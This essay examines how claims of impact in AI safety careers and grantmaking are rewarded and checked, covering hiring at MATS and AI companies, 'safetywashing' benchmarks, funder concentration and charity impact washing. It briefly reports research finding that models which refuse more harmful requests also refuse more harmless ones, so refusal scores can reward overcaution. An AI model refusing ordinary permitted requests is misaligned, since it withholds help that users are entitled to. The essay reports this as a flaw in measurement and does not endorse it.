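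Hardly anyone has both a reason and the means to check an employee's explanation that she works at a frontier AI company to influence it from inside. When a grantee reapplies, a funder can ask what came of the last grant. An employer mostly wants to know whether the employee is good at her job, and her friends can't see confidential meetings. Career advisers can't see them either, and some have ties to the companies. 80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving. A co-founder of Coefficient Giving is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours still warns readers that many jobs at these companies may be harmful.

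An employee can also defend this rationale after almost any outcome, much as an upskilling grant can count as a success whatever the trainee does next. She can credit people like herself if the company acts cautiously, and if it acts recklessly, she can argue that it would have been worse without her and now needs her even more.

Mixed motives are a reason to check the claim that people can do more good from inside a frontier AI company, but they don't refute it. People who reject the claim have incentives too. Someone who has built a career at a nonprofit or campaign group, perhaps for much less money, might find it uncomfortable to conclude that insiders do more good.

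### Stating the claim in advance

A candidate could make her claim checkable by writing it down before she accepts the job. She might estimate a 5 per cent chance that, within three years, she will change whether the company tests new models for a particular danger before its own staff use them. She would name the evidence she expects to have, such as a dated proposal and an account from the person who made the decision. She would also explain why the runner-up for the job wouldn't have proposed the same thing.

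The statement should include conditions for leaving. She might decide to leave if she has had no part in such decisions after three years, or if the company moves her from safety to capabilities work. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks. In his reply to Elmore, Jason proposed that employees publicly commit to yellow lines, at which they would seriously consider changing course, and red lines, at which they would change course. He also suggested that they live well below an AI company salary and keep enough friends elsewhere, so that they can still leave.

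Anthropic's changes in 2026 show why a yellow line is sometimes better than a red one. An employee whose red line was any weakening of the promise to pause would have left in February and missed any chance to argue for the delay Amodei announced in November. With a yellow line, she would have had to write down why she was staying and what would make her leave. But she could keep finding good reasons to stay as the company crossed one yellow line after another. She therefore needs at least one red line, and someone whose income doesn't depend on the company to tell her when the company has crossed it.

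Confidentiality limits what she can publish, and a public list of reasons to quit might put off an employer. She could instead give the statement to a friend outside the company and base her conditions on events outsiders can see, such as a change to a published safety policy.

One person's failure would show little about whether a 5 per cent estimate was right. But if 100 employees each estimated a 5 per cent chance of success and their chances were independent, about five should succeed, and the chance that none did would be under 1 per cent. Colleagues at the same company tend to succeed or fail together, so a fair test would need more people, spread across several companies. It would also have to stop 30 of them from each claiming full credit for the same decision. Nobody seems to collect these statements yet, though 80,000 Hours would be well placed to ask for them because it offers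 free individual advice to people considering these jobs.

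## What hiring and promotion reward

A company has to hire the interpretability researcher before she can influence it from inside. Employers in AI safety seem to care more about whether a candidate can do the work than about her theory of impact, so she has less reason to exaggerate her impact to them than to a funder. But she has a reason to choose work that makes her employable and then find a safety rationale for it.

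### Competition for places

Applications to MATS, the mentoring programme, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, though some of the growth probably comes from people who apply more than once. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes that summer's programme as its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. About 2,200 people applied, so roughly one in 18 got an offer. The number of applicants comes from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis hosted outside MATS's website, so its figures need some caution.

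Jobs are also scarce. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and its *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* describes hiring as hyper-selective. Because mentors are scarce, organisations look for candidates who need little supervision. Ryan Kidd, who helped direct the interview project, has written elsewhere that the field's shortage of founders, field-builders and grantmakers has produced "a highly elite set of programs and job market".

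Someone facing these odds would sensibly choose work that many employers value. 80,000 Hours advises that career capital (skills, connections and credentials that help later) can matter more than direct impact at the start of a career. This is good advice for someone who later uses her career capital to reduce risk, but people can also use it to justify almost any impressive job on safety grounds. Suppose the interpretability researcher can either study a neglected safety problem or make coding agents more reliable. If the second project would impress more employers, she can choose it and say she is preparing for safety work, and nobody is likely to check five years later whether she did any.

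An alumni survey provides a little evidence that people in the field value such signals. According to *Part C* of the same unsigned analysis, respondents most often credited MATS with giving them connections and a stronger résumé, rather than with teaching them skills directly. Opportunities also affect which subjects people study. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on why academics take up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." People who enter the area for those reasons can still use one of the 19 theories of impact on Neel Nanda's list.

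### What selectors ask for

Most of the documented criteria concern ability. In its call for applications closing in September 2026, MATS welcomes technical researchers without machine-learning experience if they show "strong reasoning and research potential". MATS said its evaluations for summer 2026 could include reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews. The table combines these criteria with what employers told MATS in interviews.

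| Selector | What it looks for | Account of impact? |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, technical applicants | Reasoning and research potential | Not among these criteria |
| MATS, policy applicants | Writing, knowledge of government, technical literacy | Not among these criteria |
| Technical safety organisations | Direct collaboration, trusted references, research taste | Not among these criteria |
| Frontier AI companies, putting safety methods into products | Senior software engineering | Not among these criteria |
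| Frontier AI companies, safety research | Particular expertise or "strong mission alignment" | Possibly, as commitment |
| Governance employers | Policy knowledge and direct government experience | Not among these criteria |

The interviews covered fewer governance employers than technical ones, and managers may not reward what they say they want. MATS also has an interest in the finding that employers value people they have watched work, because its fellowship lets employers watch fellows work.

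"Mission alignment" is the hiring criterion on which candidates could most easily exaggerate. Years of safety work are better evidence of it than an enthusiastic interview, though people can do safety work for other reasons. Commitment to one employer can also put off another. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may worry about a candidate's time at a frontier AI company, especially if the candidate still owns shares in it.

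MATS's selection process for summer 2026 seems to have given little weight to applicants' views about AI risk. Applicants first described their background, experience and motivation, and a language model then graded those who passed this stage. According to *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, another part of the unsigned analysis, the score for empirical research was 50 per cent research skills, 35 per cent technical execution and 15 per cent soft skills. A separate "ToC alignment score" (ToC presumably stands for theory of change) apparently measured how applicants prioritised AI risks. The analysis describes it as an effective screen that uses few resources. If MATS used it only as a screen, applicants needed an acceptable view of the risks, but a grander one would not have improved their chances.

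The score for research skills leaves more room for relabelling. The process multiplied it by 1 if an applicant's experience directly matched the research groups she applied to, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant who scores 80 out of 100 on everything would total 80 with a direct match but 64 with a distant one. That 16-point difference is larger than the 15 points that soft skills can contribute altogether, so she has a strong incentive to describe old work as close to the group's agenda. The analysis doesn't report how often applicants did this.

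An analysis of three MATS cohorts reports that selectors may reward the wrong thing even when they test ability. A standard coding test predicted who got into the programme. If you picked one admitted and one rejected applicant at random, the admitted one had the higher score 70 to 78 per cent of the time. But among those admitted, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may go too far, because nobody rated the rejected applicants. Coding ability could matter a great deal up to a level that nearly all the admitted applicants had reached.

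### How capability work earns safety credit

A researcher can also make her work look like safety work through her choice of benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks track how capable the models are.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests of knowledge, language and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they checked how closely the ranking of models by capability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean identical rankings, zero would mean no consistent relationship, and −100 per cent would mean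 exactly opposite rankings.

| Benchmark | Intended to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Methods for supervising AI, using questions on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
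| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The negative figures mean that more capable models did worse. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other, so the first four safety benchmarks are hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability.

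Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of capability usually adds five points on a truthfulness benchmark. A team trains a model that is two points more capable, and its truthfulness score rises by 11. Capability alone would predict ten of those points, but the team can report all 11 as progress on safety without misstating any number. A manager deciding on a promotion could find out how much the team's safety method contributed by asking for the same model's scores with and without it. Ren and colleagues found that norms such as asking for this comparison tend to be weak, because later researchers ignore them.

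They also gave the example of Google DeepMind, which had presented scores on part of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, as a safety result. That part contains questions with clear answers, which BBQ's designers included only for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Scores on it had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability.

Ren and colleagues suggested three causes of safetywashing, their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. Companies want good publicity, researchers want grants, and people tend to count anything by a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety work. The third would matter most for careers, since joining the right team could make ordinary engineering look like safety research. These are only proposed explanations, and while the correlations show that researchers have an opportunity to claim safety credit for capability work, they don't show how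 often researchers take it or whether doing so gets them promoted.

A property that correlates highly with capabilities can still matter for safety. A more truthful model may well be safer, even if it is more truthful only because it is more capable. Ren and colleagues' better argument is that if companies will improve a property anyway by building larger models, a safety researcher adds less by working on it than by working on a problem that larger models won't solve.

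The correlations also might not mean that capability improves safety. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that newer models may have had more of both capability training and safety training, so the two would rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. The commenter added that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing different models. A co-author agreed that the correlations don't show causation and may change with new training methods, but defended them as a starting point for deciding which problems will persist.

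### Newer tests of safety benchmarks

Two studies from 2026 support the warning but complicate it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, recent commercial releases often report this accuracy score as their only measure of bias, so a company could mistake better reasoning for less bias.

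However, other safety benchmarks clearly measured something besides capability. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, so a team could improve its refusal score by making its model too cautious. An improvement of this kind would also be a poor reason for a promotion, but the problem would be excessive caution rather than increased capability.

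*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time needs neither capability nor judgement, yet its headline score of 0.690 beats five of the 21 models tested.

Wang and colleagues also found that R-Judge's correlation with capability depended on how they scored it. The correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 when they averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only how often a model recognised safe records. The second figure had been 0.85 in their first nine models, which shows how misleading a small sample can be. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, likewise concludes that capability and safety improvements are only partly correlated. An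 employer should therefore ask what else would have raised a candidate's score on a safety benchmark, but shouldn't dismiss the result just because she used one.

### What former employees say about choosing projects

Former OpenAI employees describe a different pressure on safety researchers. One told Transformer anonymously that policy, communications and legal staff searched draft papers for unflattering implications. He said this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", since nobody wants to spend months on something they can't publish. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from the company's commercial side, but thought this would probably be harder now.

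Neither was describing promotions, but if papers help people get promoted or find their next job, a researcher who studies embarrassing risks will have less to show for her time than one who studies problems the company is happy to discuss. This could happen even if the company punished no one and both researchers described their impact honestly.

Commercial usefulness probably matters too. Employers told MATS that a safety method has to reduce harmful outputs without making a model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. That is a sensible requirement for a product, but it favours methods that preserve the model's usefulness over those that would make it safer but somewhat less useful.

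### Promoting the best salespeople

Very little is publicly known about how frontier AI companies decide promotions. Even a published list of criteria would not show how managers apply them. Research on sales staff is useful because it compares firms' promotion decisions with how well the people they promoted later managed.

The Peter principle is the idea that organisations promote people for success in their present job until they reach one they do badly. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2018) studied sales workers at 214 firms. There were more than 53,000 workers, about 1,500 of whom became managers during the study (Global Network for Advanced Management, 2018). A worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was 14 per cent more likely to be promoted. But when outstanding sellers became managers, their subordinates' sales tended to fall (NBER, *The Peter Principle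 Isn't Just Real, It's Costly*, 2018).

Firms could have used teamwork experience as a better sign of managerial ability. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Naked Capitalism, 2019) reports that workers with more teamwork experience tended to become better managers but were no more likely to be promoted. The researchers measured teamwork by how often workers shared credit for a sale, for example after passing a lead to a colleague. The journal version of the study used a smaller sample of 131 firms and still found evidence of the Peter principle.

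This may not be a mistake, because the hope of promotion motivates salespeople and firms may accept some poor managers in return. The study can't show whether the extra effort makes up for the worse management.

AI safety employers could make a similar trade if they promote researchers for papers or benchmark scores and give little credit for mentoring. But sales are a much better measure than anything a safety researcher produces. A firm can count sales within months, and they bring in money whoever becomes manager, while a paper may never make any model safer. The salespeople in the study weren't exaggerating, so the study doesn't show whether inflated claims win promotions. If anything, it suggests employers overlook some kinds of indirect impact because they reward the output they can count.

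### What employers can see

Employers probably depend much less on impact stories than funders do. A manager sees a researcher's experiments every week and can ask the researcher's colleagues whether she helps them. A funder may see only an application and, a year later, a short report. The employers MATS interviewed preferred to rely on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on the opinion of someone they trusted who had worked with the candidate. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some wanted four-week work trials. Employers who discount references this heavily would probably also discount a candidate's claims about preventing catastrophes.

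But some employers told MATS that even three months of observation was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Mentors may also struggle to judge a person's qualities separately. In the unsigned analysis of MATS, a single impression of overall quality accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in their ratings. This could be because good researchers are good at most things, or because mentors who like someone rate her highly on everything.

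Relying on acquaintances also favours people who already know each other. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for his research team Dovetail, told Transformer that hiring someone he knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. Hiring people he knows protects him from strangers' inflated claims, but he may still overlook errors in a theory of impact that they all share.

Even a manager who watches a researcher every day can't see how her work will affect the risk of a catastrophe in the 2030s. He can see that she fixed a safety test, and may promote her for her skill without deciding how much the fix helped the world. Her account of its importance would influence the decision more if senior people who had never worked with her made it. A company could check this by asking managers and senior reviewers to rate the same employees separately. If employees who made bold impact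 claims got higher ratings from reviewers who had read only the file, but not from managers who had seen the work, the company would have good reason to trust its managers more.

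## Few funders and few grantmakers

Few people in AI safety philanthropy judge grants for a living, and one organisation directs more than half of the money. With enough staff, a funder could watch its grantees almost as closely as a manager watches a researcher. Hiring more grantmakers would give each grant more scrutiny but wouldn't change who pays. New donors would do that, but they wouldn't give grantmakers more time to review grants.

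### Who moves the money

Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026 lists 13 funders. Many of its figures are estimates, and its count of 75 staff at Coefficient Giving includes a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 |
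| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | 1 |
| Five others | $17M | $53M | 8 |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M | 140 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72 per cent in 2025 to 54 per cent in 2026, although its own giving more than doubles. Both percentages are approximate. The $409 million is the sum of public grants from two funds, including an $85 million fund for global catastrophic risks that may cover some work unrelated to AI. Excluding that fund lowers the 2025 share to 67 per cent, while including Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants would raise it. The 2026 figure includes multi-year commitments, such as a three-year, $68 million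 renewal for the research group Epoch AI.

The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation is especially uncertain. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list. If it gave nothing this year, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62 per cent. Manifund also warns that some money appears in two rows, for example when one funder gives through another.

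Different funders can share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Other people chose those grants, though, and they are the ones an applicant has to persuade. Conversely, donors who look independent may follow the same recommendations, since Coefficient Giving said in 2025 that it advised more than 20 individual donors on AI safety.

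### What happens when grantmakers are short of time

Hazell (2026), a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guessed in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate in March 2026 and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs would raise it to between 70 and 90. Dividing Manifund's totals by 30 to 60 people gives $9 million to $19 million per grantmaker in 2025, and $31 million to $62 million in 2026 if no funder hires more grantmakers.

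Suppose a grantmaker works 1,700 hours a year and has to place $30 million. Hazell thinks he spent about a third of his time on things other than grants, such as advising grantees and writing strategy memos. If the grantmaker does the same, she has about 1,130 hours left for grants. Coefficient Giving's listed grants averaged about $1.8 million in 2025. At that size, she makes 17 grants and can spend 67 hours on each. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants averaged about $37,000 in 2022 and early 2023. At that size, she makes about 800 grants and has less than an hour and a half for each, even if she never reads an application she rejects.

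The shortage of grantmakers affects small projects most. Busy funders have a reason to make large grants to people they already trust, and to rely on references for everyone else. They may not have time to test, or even read, the theory of impact in an application for a small grant.

Coefficient Giving has responded to the shortage partly by shortening its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved an initial $10 million for him to set up an institute. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, so his mathematical ability needed little checking. But the institute is meant to build the field by encouraging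 top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and 12 days is a short time to examine whether it would.

Moving fast could still be the right decision. Coefficient Giving thinks AI might transform the world within a few years, and if so, a good grant that arrives a year late could be worth much less. A funder facing that risk should accept more mistakes, including some grants to people who exaggerated. It would be useful to know how many did, but a funder with little time to investigate before a grant probably has little time to follow up afterwards.

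The shortage also comes partly from choices about what grantmakers do. When Coefficient Giving appealed for applicants in May 2026, it expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. A part-time recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund replied that he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million each, so he couldn't see why any money would go unspent. The head of one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams said that some organisations wanted other donors, some didn't meet the funder's standard for extra money, and others were waiting for somebody to investigate them. He also expected his team's new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and on recruiting founders, which takes far longer per grant than answering applications.

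People who describe this shortage often have an interest in it. Coefficient Giving is recruiting, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, which recommends the career, acknowledges that 80,000 Hours is itself largely funded by grants. But the growth in spending is hard to dispute. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million in a year, across more than 200 grants. The letter also presents the amount of money the organisation moves per staff member as an achievement. That ratio can rise because staff become more efficient or because they check less, and outsiders can't tell which from the ratio.

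### One audience or several

When money comes from one main source, applicants learn to please that funder. If Coefficient Giving's staff find a certain route to policy influence convincing, applicants have a strong incentive to describe their work as taking that route, and many will. If the staff are wrong about the route, they will repeat the mistake in dozens of grants.

Adding funders would help, but it would also help applicants who exaggerate. Suppose each funder misjudges 40 per cent of weak projects with inflated claims and 40 per cent of good projects with modest ones.

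| | Weak project gets funded | Good project finds no funder |
|---|---|---|
| One funder, 40% errors | 40% | 40% |
| Four independent funders, 40% errors | 87% | 3% |
| One funder, 20% errors | 20% | 20% |
| Four independent funders, 20% errors | 59% | 0.2% |

With four funders, the good project almost always gets funded, but the weak one usually does too, because it has to fool only one of them. Better checking makes funders less likely to reject good projects and less likely to fund weak ones. Adding funders therefore makes sense if the main worry is overlooked projects, but giving funders more time for each decision is better if the main worry is inflated claims.

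Real funders' judgments are also less independent than those of the funders in the table. According to Manifund, the head of the Transformative AI Fund and one of its two advisers are evaluators for Lightcone Commons. The founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on the board that advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety programme. Hazell was moving from Coefficient Giving to Astralis. These people may often disagree, but they have probably heard many of the same arguments from the same colleagues.

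A separate funder seems to have helped in at least one case. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and is glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund was supporting such work in the meantime. It also tells donors that it can typically recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. One reason is that some policy groups have more influence when their money comes from someone else, as when a conservative group has recognisably conservative donors. That is plausible, but the multiple is a funder's own estimate of indirect impact, and it appears in an appeal for money.

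### Written criteria

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, complained that none of the five major institutional funders scored most AI governance applications against written criteria. He had a stake in this, since all five had declined to fund his group, which had closed for lack of money, and he thought they undervalued advocacy compared with research. But he also knew how written scoring worked, because he had spent five years refereeing grants for homelessness services. There, a rehousing programme could earn up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many apartments as it had pledged.

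He sent the five funders a draft. Some corrected facts, but by his account nothing they said changed the main claim. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and said that his own fund deliberately included people with different principles. Another grantmaker feared that advocates scored on meetings with congressional staff would schedule hundreds of useless ones. A third grantmaker had concluded that cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate that grantmakers mostly had to make their best guess.

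The funders had some standards, but they lacked a fixed set of weights that would make two evaluators likely to reach the same score. Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, had published considerations for governance grants that included the theory of change, the applicant's track record and cost-effectiveness, but it weighed them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded those with a high enough average, though no rubric defined what deserved a 3.

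Written scores based on a rubric could make decisions more consistent. In the earlier example, the right weight for the funder's estimates of indirect proposals was 0.2. If half of the variance in the funder's errors came from which evaluator read the proposal, a rubric that removed the differences between evaluators would raise that weight to about 0.33, even if the funder learned nothing new about the projects.

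Publishing the rubric is a separate decision, and it creates a risk of gaming. Looking influential is often easier than being influential, so indirect impact differs from food hygiene, which the advocate used to answer this worry. Restaurants know what inspectors look for, and the easiest way to pass is usually to wash the dishes. A rubric that gave ten points for a clear path to policy change would bring back the impact question with a score attached. A rubric that gave points for a letter from an auditor who wants the tool would be harder to game, though it would favour projects whose first step is easy to document.

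*David Kristoffersson's quick takes* suggests that funders share statistics to help applicants. Kristoffersson concedes that this could create more opportunities for gaming, but argues that if the criteria are good proxies for value, people will improve their projects as well as their applications. It is easier to write such criteria for a project's budget than for its effect on legislators.

Rubrics can also replace good judgment. Alexander Turner's evaluator supported his grant despite disagreeing with his research direction. A fund that gave points for agreeing with its research priorities might have rejected him. The advocate of rubrics would himself let grantmakers overrule the total score if they wrote down why. A funder could get much of the benefit by having two people score a few questions privately before they talk, and by publishing only what kinds of evidence it finds useful.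 Neither step would take much time, at least for large grants.

### When the grantmaker finds the project

A small group of specialists may be better at catching exaggeration than a large group following a rubric. Someone who has spent months on one part of the field hears several accounts of the same project and knows which claims everybody makes. Hazell wrote that grantmakers have to be wary of people trying to fool them. In two and a half years he found this much less of a problem than he had expected, though he would not have noticed anyone who fooled him completely.

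Applications may also matter less than they seem to, because Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it said that it almost never funded unsolicited proposals outside its organised programmes. People can still win grants by exaggerating their impact in conversation, which leaves no record to check. But applications do matter, since the 2025 call for technical research helped Coefficient Giving more than triple its spending in that area.

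A grantmaker who finds or invents a project also has an incentive to exaggerate its impact. Hazell says a big part of the job is explaining and advocating for good grants to the senior people who approve them, and that these people may have little time to investigate. Suppose a grantmaker thinks of a new organisation, persuades someone to leave a job to found it and encourages him to ask for more money. By the time she writes her recommendation, she is nearly as invested in the organisation as the founder is. If only one other person has to approve the grant, that person may be the first without a stake in the project to read its theory of impact.

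Open Philanthropy's grantmakers were reasonably well calibrated when tested, which is some reassurance, though the test covered an earlier period. A useful new test would compare their forecasts for projects they had started themselves against their forecasts for projects that came to them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive recognises a related danger he calls the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder that thinks it has all the answers starts treating grantees almost like subcontractors and stops learning from people who know more about the work.

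### Separating the idea from the applicant

Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, argues that applicants now have to diagnose what the field needs, design a project to meet that need, and show that they can carry it out, all in a single application. Good strategists are often too busy to run the project, and someone who would manage it well may have no talent for strategy. Kim proposes that specialists do the diagnosis and design and publish detailed plans, so that applicants would only have to show that they could carry one out.

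The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already does something similar. Its Launch Sequence pays $10,000 for a published proposal and $1,000 for a published idea, even if the author does not want to run the project. The institute then helps find funders and a leader. An author still has some reason to oversell an idea, but much less than someone whose next two years of salary depend on it.

This goes further than Van Nostrand's list of intermediate goals, because the funder would choose the project as well as the goal. If a funder had published a plan for an auditor's tool, the interpretability researcher would only have to show she could build it. However, her favourite problem might not be on the list, and she might then claim more enthusiasm for auditing than she feels.

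A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied to Kim that grantmakers already work on strategy, and that making grants is a good way to find out whether a strategy makes sense. Another commenter thought that people often carry out their own ideas better, though he noted that one charity incubator seems to succeed at matching founders with other people's ideas. The proposal would also make a bad diagnosis more harmful. At present, an applicant who disagrees with the main funder's strategy can propose something else. If strategists wrote all the plans, the field would have fewer inflated theories of impact, but it would also be less likely to notice if the official one was wrong. Keeping some money for applicants' own ideas would limit that risk.

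### New donors and their interests

Additional funding doesn't always come with independent judgment about how to spend it. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its career development and transition programme, and a grant to support it, to BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety. Manifund calculates that BlueDot has made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of it this year. BlueDot's staff may well choose differently from Coefficient Giving's, but they also have an interest in field-building claims, because an applicant who took BlueDot's course and then gets its grant can count as a success for both the course and the grant programme.

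The OpenAI Foundation's conflict of interest is larger. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and one of the company's co-founders runs the foundation's AI resilience team. If that stake were worth $200 billion, a 1 per cent rise in OpenAI's value would add $2 billion to the foundation's assets, or eight times what Manifund expects the foundation to give to AI safety this year. Even if the people choosing the grants are sincere, an applicant would probably expect a better reception for a proposal to help companies release models safely than for one to show that OpenAI should stop, and she might adjust her theory of impact without being asked.

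The foundation has also done little so far to relieve the shortage of grantmakers. Manifund found three named people working on AI resilience there, or about $83 million per person if the $250 million estimate is right. The foundation has no application route for AI safety work and no published list of grants that would show outsiders what it rewards.

Anthropic employees could become a bigger source of funding. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, though the pledges aren't legally binding. An engineer who has tried to put a safety method into a product could recognise an unrealistic claim about how companies will use one more quickly than an ordinary philanthropist could. But because she has built her career at a frontier AI company, she may be too easily persuaded that safety-minded people have influence there. If she still owns shares,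 she also has a financial reason to prefer research that the company can use over campaigns to slow it down.

How much these donors diversify the field depends on whom they ask for advice. If they had added $1 billion to the 2026 total, Coefficient Giving's share would have fallen from 54 to 35 per cent. But if they had followed its recommendations for half of that money, Coefficient Giving would still have chosen or recommended the grants that made up 53 per cent of the total.

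Some funders have taken steps to limit conflicts of interest. Astralis pools money from well over a dozen donors, none dominant, and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that, by default, it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. The shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither profits from companies that its policy grants might affect. This removes most of the financial motive, but perhaps not all, since Coefficient Giving also makes grants to that charity and could give it less if the shares did well. The policy also can't change personal ties, such as the marriage between one of Coefficient Giving's co-founders and Anthropic's president.

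The Survival and Flourishing Fund has created another kind of conflict of interest by seeking outside opinions. In 2026 it asked nine organisations for non-binding views on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The four it has named include the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, which work in the same field as many applicants and may compete with them for money. They are also among those best able to spot an exaggerated claim. A fund could use their knowledge more safely by asking them about specific facts, such as whether an institute uses the applicant's test, and leaving the decision to people who won't be applying for funding the next year.

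## Impact washing in charities and impact investing

Charities and investment funds have been raising money from outsiders by claiming distant benefits for much longer than AI safety groups have. Researchers can check some of these claims against tax forms, audited accounts and lists of shareholdings, so there is better evidence about how often charities and funds exaggerate and what makes them stop.

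Impact washing means presenting an activity as more beneficial than the evidence shows, to attract money, staff or approval. The Financial Inclusion Centre (2024) thinks it gets less scrutiny than its "twin", greenwashing. The Centre's examples include financial institutions relabelling ordinary profit-seeking finance as social impact finance.

### Four ways to overstate a benefit

Some reports are false. One American charity's tax form showed no fundraising costs, while its audited accounts showed more than $500,000. According to *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits*, nobody at the charity had noticed the discrepancy by the time researchers asked about it almost a year later. A false report can be a mistake, and this one would be impact washing only if somebody had left the costs out to please donors.

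Selective reporting can mislead people without any false statement. Since 2006, investment institutions have been able to sign the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-supported pledge to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they invest. *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) identified some American signatories that either reported ignoring ESG issues when choosing shares or reported nothing about them. A client who hears only that such a firm has signed gets a true but very incomplete account.

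An organisation can also count its outputs as if they were outcomes. In an interview with Byrne (2024), *Thought Leadership At UC-Davis Graduate School Of Management*, the accounting researcher Michelle Yetman gave the example of a food bank. A food bank can buy plenty of food, but that does little good unless the food reaches hungry people.

Finally, people can claim credit for results that would have happened anyway. Suppose a fund buys shares in a wind-turbine maker from another investor and reports the emissions that the turbines avoid. The company gets no money from the sale and would probably have built the same turbines whoever owned the shares, so the fund may not have reduced emissions.

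### Fundraising costs that disappear

Donors can't easily see whether a charity does any good, so many look at how much of its spending goes to programmes rather than fundraising and administration. American charities report these amounts publicly on tax Form 990. Among those that received at least $50,000 in private contributions in 2000, 37 per cent reported no costs for fundraising or special events, according to The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising*. Hardly any charity can raise $5 million without spending money on fundraising, yet more than 18 per cent of those that raised at least that much also reported no such costs.

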